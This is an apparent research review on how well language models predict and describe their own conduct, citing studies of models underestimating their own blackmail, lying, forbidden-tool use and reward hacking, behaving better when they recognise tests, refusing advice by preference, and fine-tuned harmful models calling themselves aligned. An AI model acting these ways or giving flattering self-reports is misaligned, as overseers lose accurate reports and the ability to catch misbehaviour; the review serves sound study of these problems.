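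General knowledge can also predict some kinds of behavior. Only about 10% of the variation in reward hacking was model-specific, and other models' behavior predicted it with a correlation of +0.89. So a model that can judge which subjects are hard might also predict where it will reward hack, without knowing much about itself. That ability would help little in predicting which airline rules it will break.

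Models also needed the exact questions to predict their accuracy well. When the description included only the subject, they predicted their accuracy (+0.06) about as poorly as their conduct (+0.04 on average).

Blandfort and Pawar compare how well models predict their own behavior with how accurately they answer MMLU questions, but not with how well they predict that accuracy. Across the 12 models, those that answered more questions correctly tended to predict themselves somewhat better from descriptions (a correlation of 0.48), though with so few models this could easily be chance (p ≈ 0.12). When the models saw the exact items, there was almost no correlation (0.04).

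### How far off the percentages are

Correlation shows only whether a model ranks situations correctly, so Blandfort and Pawar also report the signed bias. When models predicted their own behavior from descriptions, their predictions were 19 points too low on average. The table gives the bias in percentage points when the same question is asked about the model itself and about AI agents in general.

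| Behavior | Predictions about itself | Predictions about AI agents in general |
|---|---|---|
| Using a forbidden tool (*PropensityBench*) | −42 | −35 |
| Lying under pressure | −34 | −19 |
| Blackmail, leaking and lethal inaction | −33 | −17 |
| Breaking the airline's policy | −12 | −5 |
| Giving in to a user | −8 | +5 |
| Reward hacking | −2 | +31 |
| Answering questions correctly | −8 | −15 |

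Models gave more flattering estimates when asked about themselves than when asked about AI agents in general. Their estimates for themselves were 15 points lower on average across the six kinds of misbehavior and 7 points higher for accuracy.

That 15-point shift is the difference between two predictions, not a measure of their error. On reward hacking, the models' predictions about themselves were nearly right on average, while their predictions about agents in general were 31 points too high. On *PropensityBench*, the models predicted they would never use the forbidden tool, but they used it 42% of the time on average. Only about 6 points of that 42-point error came from asking the models about themselves rather than about AI agents in general. The rest came from greatly underestimating how often agents in general misbehave.

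The generic question also didn't make individual predictions more accurate. With the exact items, it reduced the average bias from −9 points to −2, but the mean absolute error was 24 points, compared with 23 for the question about the model itself. Predictions that are too high in some cases and too low in others can average out to almost no bias. The generic question would therefore still help an overseer estimate an overall rate, but it would help little in estimating the rate in a particular situation.

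Describing a behavior more explicitly can lower a model's prediction of how often it will behave that way. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite predicted an average reward hacking rate of 75% from the ordinary description, but 0% when the description said it would be picking a wrong answer for points. DeepSeek V4 Flash's prediction fell from 44% to 8%. Both descriptions covered the same situation, so the drop must have come from how bad the behavior sounded.

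Models' predictions of their own behavior can also be close to correct on average without showing which runs will fail. In *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026), three models said in every run that they were strongly or absolutely committed to following their rules, but broke them under pressure in 2.9% to 6.2% of runs. Read as predictions of 100% compliance, these statements were only a few percentage points too high. But because the models made the same kind of commitment every time, the statements didn't help identify the runs in which they would break the rules. The researchers suggest that questions about specific scenarios might have distinguished the runs better.

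The *PropensityBench* rate also counts a run as a failure if the agent uses the forbidden tool even once. Suppose an agent has a 5% chance of doing so at each of 13 levels of pressure, including the start. The chance that it does so at some point is

$$1 - 0.95^{13} \approx 0.49.$$

A model could be nearly right that it would resist pressure at any given moment and still badly underestimate how often it would fail during a long job. This can explain only part of the underestimate, since five of the six smaller models still predicted a failure rate of exactly 0% after reading a full description of how the pressure would grow.

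### Training a model on its own record

Models might predict their own behavior badly only because they have never seen a record of it. Blandfort and Pawar tested this by fine-tuning four models on such records. They used yes-or-no questions about attitudes and behavior, some worded so that "yes" expressed a trait and others so that "no" did. They measured how much more often a model expressed the trait when that meant answering "yes" than when it meant answering "no". This gap varied greatly between models, so general knowledge about models wouldn't be enough to predict it.

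In each training example, the model saw several questions of one kind and had to predict how many times it would say yes in 100 similar cases. The correct answer was the rate the researchers had measured. They then tested the models on 40 categories of question that were not in the training data.

| Model | Correlation before training | Correlation after training | Average change in the behavior itself |
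|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.46 | 0.74 to 0.93 | 27 points |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.76 | 0.85 to 0.95 | 12 points |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.76 | 0.94 to 0.95 | 5 points |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | −0.17 | 0.71 to 0.72 | 4 points |

All four models learned to predict the gap much better. But training also changed their behavior, as the last column shows, so the record they had learned from was partly out of date. Training them again on a new record could change their behavior again. The table gives ranges because the predictions can be scored against the model's behavior before or after training. Blandfort and Pawar conclude that Llama's predictions partly described its behavior before training, but the labels on their published figures imply that the predictions fit its behavior after training better. The change in behavior is clearer than its effect on the accuracy of Llama's predictions.

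Training can also make a model easier to predict, even from other models' behavior. After training, the correlation between Gemma's predictions and its actual behavior on the demographic bias test rose by 0.41. The correlation between the other models' average behavior and Gemma's also rose, by 0.12, because training had made Gemma more like them. Subtracting this leaves a gain of 0.29 that might reflect self-knowledge. The other three models had smaller gains on this test, and none of the four improved across all the tests.

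The researchers also trained Llama to predict a property of its next reply, using the kind of training Binder and colleagues had used. Its accuracy on new prompts rose from 46% to 74%, but its predictions of how it would behave across situations barely changed, with the average correlation going from +0.18 to +0.19. Learning to predict one reply therefore did not carry over to predicting a rate, even though both are forms of self-prediction.

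One way to reduce the problem of changing behavior is to hold the behavior steady during training. Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, trained Qwen3-8B to predict whether its response would change if a cue in the prompt were removed or altered. For instance, the cue might be a hint that the answer is A, or a stated role for the user in a request the model might refuse. They used the training objective

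$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{explanation}} + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{old}} \,\|\, p_{\text{new}}),$$

where the first term penalizes wrong predictions and the second penalizes the model for behaving differently from the way it did before training. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, and λ sets how much the second term counts.

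The model's behavior still changed a little, but the training data described its old behavior. When the old and new behavior called for different predictions, the model's prediction matched the new behavior in 79% of cases for the hints, 82% for judgments of people's moral dilemmas and 63% for refusals. Without the penalty on changed behavior, the predictions matched the old behavior better.

Outdated records are therefore less of an obstacle than Blandfort and Pawar's experiment suggests, at least for predictions about a single prompt. Guo and colleagues didn't test whether the method can predict rates across many situations or behavior in long tasks with tools. Given the cross-training result in *Would this change your answer?*, such predictions may not need private knowledge either.

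### Limits of the evidence

In the tests with tools, models had to predict a long interaction from only its beginning. An agent can't know from a customer's first message exactly how the customer will argue later. Poor predictions on these tests may therefore reflect the difficulty of forecasting long interactions more than a lack of self-knowledge. The blackmail scenarios are an exception because the models saw the complete instructions and emails and still predicted blackmail rates close to 0%.

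Some of the newest models (Claude Sonnet 5 with reasoning, and GPT-5.5 with and without it) never used the forbidden tool in any *PropensityBench* condition in the sample. Their correlations are undefined because their behavior did not vary, so Blandfort and Pawar left them out of the averages. All 12 models said they would never use the tool on *PropensityBench*, and these three were right. Including them would reduce the average bias there from −42 points to about −32. An overseer still could not use the answer to decide which models to trust, because the models that did use the tool gave it too.

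These models may also have behaved well because they recognized the tests. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) found that leading models could tell tests from real use much better than chance. In one of Anthropic's blackmail experiments, the researchers told Claude Opus 4 to first consider whether it was in a test. It committed blackmail in 55.1% of runs where it said the situation was real and 6.5% of runs where it said it was in a test. The researchers caution that these statements may not reflect what drove the model's behavior. However, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues in which reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were being tested.

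Models' ability to recognize tests can't easily explain why they understate their misbehavior. If they behave better in tests than in real use, their real rates of misbehavior are even higher than the measured ones, and their predictions are even further off. A newer model's perfect record in a test may also not carry over to real use.

Blandfort and Pawar found that self-predictions from the exact items still correlated with the model's own behavior after removing what the other models' behavior already predicted (+0.12, 95% interval 0.05 to 0.20). Most of this correlation came from the tests of demographic bias and sycophancy. It could reflect a small amount of self-knowledge. But the models may instead have read the items carefully and happened to pick up something the other models' average had missed, in which case a different model reading the same items might have predicted the behavior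 just as well.

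## When do a model's statements about its character match its conduct?

Models also describe themselves in general terms, for example as careful, as intending to resist pressure, as preferring one charity to another, or even as misaligned, meaning that they pursue harmful aims. Researchers can't compute an ECE for these descriptions because they contain no percentages, but can check whether they match what the model does. Blandfort and Pawar found that models' forecasts of their own conduct mostly describe AI assistants in general. Some broader self-descriptions are more accurate than these forecasts.

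### Personality questionnaires

Psychologists often describe human personality with five broad traits, called the Big Five: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) gave a Big Five questionnaire and a self-control questionnaire to six small base models and the assistants built from them. The assistants described themselves as more open, more agreeable and less neurotic than the base models did. Their Big Five answers also varied about 40% less than the base models' answers when the researchers repeated the questions.

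The researchers then tested 12 assistants on tasks adapted from psychology. In a card game, a model decides how many of 32 cards to turn over, knowing that some carry penalties. In a sycophancy test, it answers a moral dilemma and then sees the dilemma again with a user's opposing opinion. Other tasks measured stereotyped associations and honesty. The researchers defined honesty partly as how well a model's confidence matched its accuracy on factual questions.

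Research on people predicts the direction of many relationships between traits and behavior, such as more extraverted people tending to take more risks. In the models, only about 24% of the relationships were statistically significant, and 52% of those went in the expected direction, compared with 50% by chance. GPT-4o's results matched the human direction in 68% of cases and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's in 64%, but only Qwen3 235B, at 82%, was clearly above chance.

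This test is a slightly unfair measure of how accurately models describe themselves. A model could describe its extraversion accurately and still fail if extraversion doesn't go with risk-taking in models. The analysis also compared runs of the same model that differed only in prompt, temperature and random seed. If a model describes itself almost identically in every run, its self-descriptions vary too little to show much correlation with its behavior.

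The researchers got a clearer result when they used instructions to change the models' self-descriptions. Models told to play an agreeable character rated themselves as much more agreeable, but their sycophancy did not reliably change. Telling models to play a self-controlled character likewise changed their self-ratings but not their risk-taking.

Human personality traits might be the wrong terms for describing language models. So for *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) wrote 300 questionnaire items about assistant behaviors, such as refusing too readily or adding disclaimers. Each of the 25 models answered every item 30 times. The models also replied to ordinary user prompts, and 151 people rated a sample of these replies.

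The average correlation between a model's description of itself and people's ratings of it was only 0.09. For caution it was −0.14, although human raters and LLM judges agreed fairly well about which models were cautious (0.63). Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than the average model, but people rated it slightly more guarded than average. Models did best at describing how wordy they were, with a correlation of 0.40, though with 25 models even that could be chance.

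### One conversation or two

Broad traits predict specific acts poorly in people too, with correlations that rarely exceed 0.20. People's intentions to perform a specific act predict it better, with a correlation of about 0.47. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han et al., 2026) therefore compared the Big Five with questions based on the theory of planned behavior, which treats intention as the most direct predictor of behavior. A Big Five item might ask whether the model sees itself as cautious, while a planned-behavior item asks whether it intends to flip cards carefully in a particular card game.

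The later study tested 11 models on four tasks similar to those in the earlier study. Each model answered under 54 conditions, which combined different temperatures, random seeds and system prompts with questionnaires about opposite policies, such as avoiding losses or seeking gains. The table shows the average correlation between the models' behavior and their answers to the specific questions.

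| Task | Questions and task in the same conversation | Questions and task in separate conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty | +0.67 | +0.53 |
| Sycophancy | +0.47 | −0.07 |
| Card game | +0.22 | +0.12 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 |

In a single conversation, the correlation between the model's statements and its conduct averaged +0.40 across the first three tasks, within the range found in people. No Big Five trait exceeded +0.07 on the same tasks. Matching the human range is a modest standard, since a correlation of 0.40 accounts for only 16% of the variation. The human studies also compare different people, while this one compares different runs of the same model.

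Agreement is higher within one conversation because the model's answers are still in its context when it acts. If a model has just written that it intends to hold its ground, that statement is part of its input when the user objects. The questionnaire works like a weak instruction, even without an explicit request for consistency. Kocielnik and colleagues found that models tended to adopt whatever policy the questionnaire described.

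When the questionnaire and the task are in separate conversations, the questionnaire can't influence the model's behavior on the task. The models' answers about sycophancy were fairly similar in the same-conversation and separate-conversation setups (a correlation of 0.59), but their sycophantic behavior was not (−0.02). This suggests that, for sycophancy, the questionnaire had helped produce the behavior that the answers seemed to predict. Behavior on the honesty task was more stable between setups (0.45), and most of the agreement between answers and behavior remained when the conversations were separate.

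The negative correlation for implicit bias may partly come from the scoring, which reverses the sign of the behavior score depending on which policy the questionnaire described. Suppose a model shows the same stereotyped associations in every run, endorses a policy of avoiding bias and rejects the opposite policy. Its behavior scores low under the policy it endorses and high under the one it rejects. The correlation is then strongly negative even though the behavior never changed.

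Of the 11 models, only Claude 4.5 Haiku (+0.65) and Llama 3.3 70B (+0.66) still showed clear positive agreement across separate conversations. Qwen3 235B, the exception in *The Personality Illusion*, fell from +0.72 to −0.14. Claude 3.7 Sonnet tended to act against its stated intentions even within one conversation (−0.53).

A developer who interviews a model before releasing it is relying on its answers to hold in later conversations. For most of these models, a stated intention to resist a user's pressure would not help the developer predict whether the model would resist. The developer could paste the statement into the deployed model's instructions, which might well improve its behavior. But the statement would then be an instruction, and the developer still wouldn't know how the model behaves without it.

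Giving the models characters to play made their self-descriptions more consistent across conversations, but the nine models whose self-descriptions hadn't agreed with their conduct still showed no agreement.

### Tendencies instilled by training

Models describe themselves more accurately when researchers train a tendency into them and then ask about it. In *Tell me about yourself* (2025), Betley, Bao and colleagues fine-tuned models on examples of behavior such as risk-seeking choices. The models then described themselves as risk-seeking, even though the training examples never described the behavior and the questions gave no hints. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) found that a very small trained add-on to a network could produce this ability, and that what the model learned was specific to one domain.

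A label like "risk-seeking" is vague, and a model has a fair chance of guessing it. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, asked for much more precise descriptions. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on the choices of 100 characters, such as Macbeth choosing between two condos. The options always differed in five attributes, such as ceiling height and square footage. For each character, the researchers drew five random weights *w<sub>i</sub>* between −100 and 100, and the character chose the option *o* with the higher value of

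$$U(o) = \sum_{i=1}^{5} w_i\, o_i,$$

where *o<sub>i</sub>* is the option's value on attribute *i*, on a common scale. The training data included 50 choices per character but never the weights.

Plunkett and colleagues then asked the models, in separate conversations, how heavily they weighed each attribute, and compared the answers with the weights inferred from the models' choices.

| Correlation between reported and actual weights | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
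|---|---|---|
| Before any training | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| After training on choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| After further training on accurate reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |

The models couldn't have produced these results from common sense, because the weights were random. Macbeth, for example, was as likely to prefer low ceilings as high ones. The last row covers characters whose weights were not in the report training, so the models had learned something more general about describing their choices. The training also improved reports about new characters whose preferences had never been trained into the models, from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o. Self-report training can therefore transfer, at least between reports of the same kind.

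These results don't show that the models introspect. Plunkett and colleagues note that training on the choices may also have inclined the models to give the matching description.

A model can also act on a preference long before it can describe it. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau, 2026) repeated the experiment with Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. Models of every size learned to make the right choices, but only the largest began to report its new preferences accurately. The paper also tracked the 32-billion-parameter model over time in a separate, lighter training run.

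| Point in training | Correlation of choices with the intended preferences | Correlation of reports with the model's own choices |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint 1,000 | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| Checkpoint 3,000 | 0.92 | 0.83 |

Someone who questioned this model at the earlier checkpoint would have learned little about preferences that already guided its choices. A model's ability to report its preferences also seems to depend on where in the network they are located. The 14-billion-parameter model couldn't report its preferences after ordinary training, but it reported them much better when the researchers trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 of its 40 layers.

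### Models that call themselves misaligned

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, can make it harmful on unrelated topics, an effect called emergent misalignment. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026), Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff tested whether models' self-descriptions change along with their behavior. They trained three sizes of GPT-4.1 on wrong answers to trivia questions or on insecure code, then tried to reverse the effect by training on correct answers or secure code.

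At each stage, the researchers gave the models 320 provocative prompts and scored the most harmful of ten replies to each. They also asked the models in several ways whether they were harmless or harmful. The table shows both scores on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged across the three model sizes.

| Training | Measured harmfulness | Self-assessed harmfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong trivia answers | 0.71 | 0.62 |
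| Wrong answers, then correct ones | 0.43 | 0.14 |
| Insecure code | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| Insecure code, then secure code | 0.24 | 0.23 |

Before any of this training, measured harmfulness averaged 0.07. Across all 15 versions of the models, measured and self-assessed harmfulness had a rank correlation of 0.79. This correlation is among the best evidence that a model's general statements about itself can change along with its conduct.

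However, the self-assessments recovered more than the behavior did. In the second row, the full-size GPT-4.1 was mostly repaired, with a harmfulness score of 0.18. The averages imply that the two smaller models still scored about 0.56, down only slightly from 0.67, yet their self-assessments averaged 0.21 at most. A developer who relied on these self-assessments would have greatly overestimated how well the repair had worked.

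Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) found a more serious exception in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5 32B on six kinds of harmful data and made each resulting model choose which of two descriptions it resembled more, one of a clearly aligned AI system and one of a clearly misaligned one.

| Fine-tuned on | Prompts with at least one harmful reply in ten | Chose the misaligned description |
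|---|---|---|
| Risky financial, extreme sports or bad medical advice | 87–93% | 96–100% |
| Insecure code | 65% | 0% |
| Bad legal advice | 92% | 0% |
| Bad security advice | 97% | 0% |

The last two models were among the most harmful of the six, yet both always described themselves as aligned. When the researchers showed the insecure-code model one of its own harmful replies beside an alternative and asked which it would be more likely to write, it picked its own reply only 14% of the time.

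Part of the difference from the GPT-4.1 results comes from how the question was asked. The three models that called themselves aligned when choosing between two descriptions scored between 0.28 and 0.41 for misalignment on rating questions like those in the GPT-4.1 study, up from 0.04 before fine-tuning. The ratings therefore revealed some of the change that didn't show in the models' choice of description.

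Weckauff and colleagues suggest that some kinds of harmful data teach a model to play a malicious character. Such a character would call itself malicious, so the model could describe itself correctly without examining itself. Other data may change how the model behaves without much changing how it describes itself.

### Preferences and what follows from them

The experiments above instilled tendencies artificially. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, studied whether models' existing preferences predict their later behavior. They had five leading models compare 72 potential donation recipients in pairs. A direct ranking of half of the recipients gave almost the same order as the comparisons, with rank correlations of 0.91 to 0.92.

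In separate queries, the models advised a user on which of two recipients to donate to, and their advice correlated almost perfectly with their preferences (0.94 to 0.98). This is unsurprising, because "Which do you prefer?" and "Which should I donate to?" are nearly the same question. The refusals are more informative. All five models refused more often to give advice when the choice involved recipients they liked less (0.57 to 0.83), although nobody had told them to act on their preferences.

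The models' preferences had little effect on how well they worked. Researchers told the models that correct answers to reading questions would help a user win money for a particular recipient. Two models were slightly more accurate for recipients they preferred. In one of them, accuracy rose from 88.9% for the least preferred recipients to 89.5% for the most preferred. A third model tended to be less accurate for recipients it preferred, and the other two showed no clear difference.

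Slama and colleagues found no effect on longer tasks with tools, but they tested only ten recipients per model and could have missed a small effect. *Value Leakage* (2026) reports that models' persistence in an agentic task depends on who receives the resulting donation.

Models' stated preferences can also be more flattering than their choices. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) compared the two in three games where the models' own payoff conflicted with other interests. The models expressed more concern for others and the environment than their choices showed. Their choices in one game helped predict their choices in another, so past behavior may be a better guide to a model's conduct than a statement of values.

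### From a description to a probability

A model's statements are more likely to match its conduct when the questions are specific, when they are asked in the same conversation as the task, or when the tendency was strongly trained, but none of these guarantees a match. Answers to Big Five questions failed to predict behavior even in the same conversation as the task. Answers to specific questions about sycophancy failed to predict behavior in a separate conversation. The model trained on bad legal advice had a strong harmful tendency and denied it. Where statements did predict behavior across conversations, the behavior was usually stable. A preference between two charities doesn't depend much on how a conversation goes, whereas giving in to a user does.

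Even a correct description is not a calibrated probability. "I am risk-seeking" could be true of a model that takes the risky option 60% of the time and of one that takes it 95% of the time. The same problem arises with numerical descriptions, such as the weights in Plunkett and colleagues' experiment. They inferred the models' weights with logistic regression, which in its simplest form gives the chance of choosing option *A* over option *B* as

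$$\Pr(A) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\sum_i w_i (a_i - b_i)}}.$$

Suppose the sum is 1 for one pair of condos, so the model chooses *A* 73% of the time. If the model reports every weight as twice its true size, the reported weights still correlate perfectly with the true ones. But the sum becomes 2, which implies that the model would choose *A* 88% of the time. Correlation doesn't measure the scale of the weights, just as AUROC doesn't measure the overall level of a set of predictions.

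Weckauff and colleagues also had each fine-tuned model predict, before replying to a prompt, how harmful a judge would rate its reply on a scale from 1 to 5. All the models overestimated the harm of replies that turned out harmless and underestimated the harm of replies that turned out harmful. The models that had correctly called themselves misaligned predicted no better than those that had called themselves aligned.

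A model that always predicted its own average score would be perfectly calibrated and still show this pattern, so the pattern alone doesn't prove that the forecasts were miscalibrated.

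## Why would a model be calibrated on facts but not on itself?

The best assistants state reasonably well-calibrated confidence about many facts, and models can rank requests by how likely they are to refuse them. But from a description alone, models can barely predict when they would lie, give in to a user or misuse a tool. The table lists five possible explanations, more than one of which could be true.

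| Explanation | Why facts would be easier | What we should see if it is right |
|---|---|---|
| Computation | A model can form a short answer in one step, but a long task depends on events that haven't happened yet | Predictions get worse as tasks get longer |
| Training signal | Training text covers the world but not the model itself | Predictions describe AI assistants in general |
| Framing | Saying "I would" invites the approved answer, while naming a capital doesn't | Errors lean toward the approved answer and shrink when the question is about someone else |
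| Moving target | Predicting a fact doesn't change it, but learning to predict one's own behavior can change that behavior | Predictions fit the model's old behavior |
| Separate machinery | Describing an action and choosing it may depend on different activity in the network | Changing one leaves the other as it was |

The lack of a training signal fits the most evidence, because it best explains why a model's predictions match other models' behavior almost as well as its own. Framing mainly explains why models understate their misbehavior. Models predict their own refusals well, but this doesn't help us choose between explanations, because computation, training signal and framing would all lead us to expect it. A refusal usually shows in the first sentence, text about AI assistants often describes refusals, and the approved response to a harmful request is usually what the model does.

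### One step or twenty

A language model produces text one token at a time, and each token takes one pass through the network. For "What is the capital of Australia?", a single pass can produce both the answer and an estimate of how consistently the model would give it. No single pass can do both for a long task, because the model's tenth action depends on what its first nine did, and on error messages and replies that don't exist when it makes the prediction.

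Small errors also add up over a long task. Suppose an agent gets each step right 98% of the time, needs all 20 steps to go right, and makes mistakes independently. Its chance of success is

$$0.98^{20} \approx 0.67.$$

If the agent is 98% reliable at each step but believes it is 99% reliable, it will predict a 0.99<sup>20</sup>, or about 82%, chance of getting through 20 steps without a failure. Its true chance is about 67%, so an error of one point per step grows to 15 points. Over 100 steps, the agent would predict 37% when its true chance was 13%.

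Even an agent that knows it gets exactly 98% of steps right can't predict from that alone how often it will complete a 20-step task. If all its mistakes fall in the same 2% of tasks, it completes 98% of them. If no task contains more than one mistake, 20 × 2% = 40% of tasks go wrong, and it completes only 60%. To predict its success, the agent also has to know how its mistakes cluster and how often it can recover from them.

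Blandfort and Pawar give a related reason why training might help a model predict its short answers but not its conduct. The forward pass that produces a short answer contains the information needed to predict it, so training can teach the model to use that information in its prediction. No single pass contains the rate at which the model behaves a certain way across many situations. That rate depends on how the model would respond to each situation, so training can at most teach the model to recite it. This is their interpretation of the results, which they didn't test by examining the network's internals.

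Some information about a longer reply is available early. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026) found that assistants given an open-ended prompt largely settle on a topic before writing the first word, whereas base models don't. But predicting how a customer service conversation will end requires much more information than the topic of a reply.

Length can't explain everything, though. On four short text tests, covering demographic bias, accuracy, sycophancy and reward hacking, the models Blandfort and Pawar tested saw the exact items. Their self-predictions still had an average correlation with their actual behavior of only 0.32 for the smaller models and 0.36 for the frontier models. Coding agents also judged their success poorly after they had finished, when they had no future steps to foresee but still had to work out whether the code was right.

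A researcher could test the computation explanation by asking an agent to estimate its chance of getting the next step right and its chance of completing the whole task. If the first estimate was accurate and the second was much too high, the agent would be failing to combine the chances of success at each step. If both were wrong, the length of the task wouldn't be the main problem.

### What training rewards

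If a model is too sure that Sydney is Australia's capital, pretraining on text about Canberra will correct it. Nothing comparable in pretraining corrects a wrong belief about its own sycophancy, because the training text describes people and earlier AI systems, and the model never sees the consequences of its own output. Asvin G. and Lindsey conclude that pretraining gives a model no incentive to recognize its own text or model the consequences of its actions.

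Preference training doesn't supply the missing incentive either, according to Blandfort and Pawar. It rewards replies that people like. If an assistant says it would stand firm against a user, usually nobody checks whether it later does, so a false prediction can earn as much reward as a true one.

Training text contains many descriptions of introspection, and a model can learn to imitate them. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) asked Gemini 1.5 Pro to write a short poem about elephants and describe how it wrote it. Gemini's account included reading the poem aloud several times, which it had no way of doing. Similarly, Scientific American reported that Claude explained its arithmetic by the textbook method when its network had used a different one.

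Imitation might still produce some real self-knowledge. *Skepticism about introspection in LLMs* argues that introspection offers little advantage to a system that predicts text written by others. A reader adds in a reply that predicting people who introspect trains a model as an actor. But the reader also allows that if a model's processing were close enough to a human's, examining itself might be the easiest way to imitate those people.

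If models learn about themselves mainly from text about AI assistants, their self-descriptions should resemble one another, as they did among the six smaller models in Blandfort and Pawar's study. On average, a model's predictions about its own demographic bias had a correlation of 0.74 with another model's predictions about itself, but 0.35 with its own behavior. For predictions about accuracy by subject, the averages were 0.38 and 0.12.

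The researchers also asked these six models to predict one another's accuracy by name. The other five all predicted Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy across subjects better than Llama did when asked about "Llama 3.3 70B", with correlations of 0.29 to 0.50 compared with Llama's 0.07. Llama was an extreme case, since on average the models predicted themselves about as well as they predicted each other.

The explanation also fits Variengien's finding that recent models underestimate their abilities, but it fits less well with the overconfidence of coding agents.

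A model may have an ability that its training gave it no incentive to learn. Asvin G. and Lindsey gave each of five assistants its own replies and other models' replies to the same prompts. Every assistant was more certain about the next word when reading its own text, but the researchers found no such gap in the base version of Llama 3.1 70B. Post-training therefore gave the assistant some sensitivity to its own text, even though the training methods that first produced the effect didn't require the model to learn from its own output.

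### Answering as "I"

Blandfort and Pawar tested framing by changing only the last part of a question. They described a situation in the second person ("you"), then asked how often either the model itself or a typical capable AI agent would behave in a certain way. Exactly zero was the answer in 72% of cases when the question was about the model itself, compared with 49% when it was about a typical agent.

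A model asked what it would do often seems to state a policy, such as "I would not", whereas it estimates a frequency when asked what a typical assistant would do. In one case, the model reasoned that a typical assistant gives a lot of weight to a confident user, and predicted that the assistant would give in 100 times out of 100. "I would not" may be a sincere statement of what the model is supposed to do and still be a poor prediction of what it will do.

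But a question can get the approved answer without the word "I", just by naming a particular assistant. On *PropensityBench*, the six smaller models predicted almost no use of the forbidden tool by any model in the group, whether the question named them or another model.

Changing the wording of the descriptions affected the size of the correlations but didn't reveal knowledge specific to the model, which suggests that framing isn't the main obstacle. The researchers rewrote the descriptions in the third person, so that "you" appeared only in the final question, if at all. Predictions about the model itself then had a correlation of 0.07 with its behavior, compared with 0.06 for predictions about a typical assistant. When the models saw the exact items, every combination of wording gave a correlation between 0.32 and 0.38.

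Framing could also explain errors in the other direction, such as Llama 3.1 405B predicting far more refusals than it made, since refusing is the approved response to a harmful request. But framing can't explain why GPT-5.2-Codex and Gemini overestimated each other's patches as well as their own.

### Predictions that change the behavior

Canberra stays the capital of Australia whatever a model predicts. A model's own behavior may not stay the same, as Blandfort and Pawar found when they fine-tuned models on their own records. They call this a fixed-point problem, and a simplified version shows why. Let *f*(*p*) be how often the model behaves in a certain way after training to predict a rate of *p*. The prediction is correct only if

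$$f(p) = p.$$

Suppose a model gives in to users 40% of the time, and training it to predict a rate *p* changes its actual rate to *f*(*p*) = 0.2 + 0.25*p*. Training it to predict 40% lowers the actual rate to 30%. Training it to predict 30% then lowers the actual rate to 27.5%. After a few more rounds, the predicted and actual rates are both about 26.7%.

A matching rate always exists if *f* is continuous, so this problem doesn't rule out calibration, but repeated training may not find that rate. If each correction changes the behavior more than it changes the prediction, the rates can swing back and forth without settling. Real training also changes many behaviors at once, which makes the process harder to control.

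Turning reasoning on or off can also change a model's behavior. Claude Sonnet 5 answered one of Blandfort and Pawar's questions about its record on *PropensityBench* when reasoning was on, but refused when it was off. A prediction a model makes in one setting may therefore be wrong about its behavior in the other.

This explains why the gap is hard to close, but not why it exists. In most of the experiments, an unmodified model made its prediction in one conversation and acted in another. The predictions were often wrong even though they couldn't have changed the behavior.

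### Separate directions for describing and acting

A model might describe itself inaccurately because its descriptions and its choices depend on different activity inside the network. Comparing a model's questionnaire answers with its choices on a task can't show this, since the two prompts may put the network into different states. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (Kocielnik, Song and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by making the same internal change during both the questionnaire and the task.

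They used activation steering, which adds a fixed pattern, called a direction, to a model's internal activity. To find a direction for risk-taking, they typically recorded the model's activity on risk-seeking and risk-averse text and subtracted one average from the other. They then added the direction at the same strength while the model answered a questionnaire and again while it performed a task. One questionnaire covered general personality and the other covered risky activities. The tasks were a card game and a game of pumping up a balloon that may burst.

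The study tested four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The table shows the median effect of each kind of direction, measured in standard deviations of the effects of random directions. The researchers counted an effect as real only if it was above 3.5 standard deviations.

| Direction built from | Effect on risk-taking | Effect on self-description |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own choices in the task | 42.1 | 1.8 |
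| Instructions to take or avoid risks in the task | 6.2 | 6.9 (personality), 33.4 (risky activities) |
| Descriptions of people who take risks | 0.7 | 6.6 |
| Broad personality profiles | 0.4 | 8.9 |

Directions built from descriptions of people made the models describe themselves as bigger risk-takers without making them take more risks. Directions built from the models' own choices made them take more risks but didn't change how they described themselves. Only the task instructions changed both, and much of their effect on behavior seemed to come from cues about quantity. For example, an instruction to flip as many cards as possible can push a model toward larger numbers in general. After the researchers removed such cues, 32% of the instructions' effect on behavior remained, compared with 74% for directions built from the models' own choices.

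To check whether the two kinds of direction overlapped, the researchers took a direction *v* that changed behavior and removed any part it shared with the directions that changed self-description:

$$v' = v - \sum_i (v \cdot q_i)\,q_i,$$

where the *q<sub>i</sub>* are perpendicular directions of length 1 that together cover the ones to be removed. If *v* had worked through a shared sense of risk, *v′* should have done much less. It kept 92% to 97% of its effect. The reverse test, on the task instructions' effect on self-description, gave 102%.

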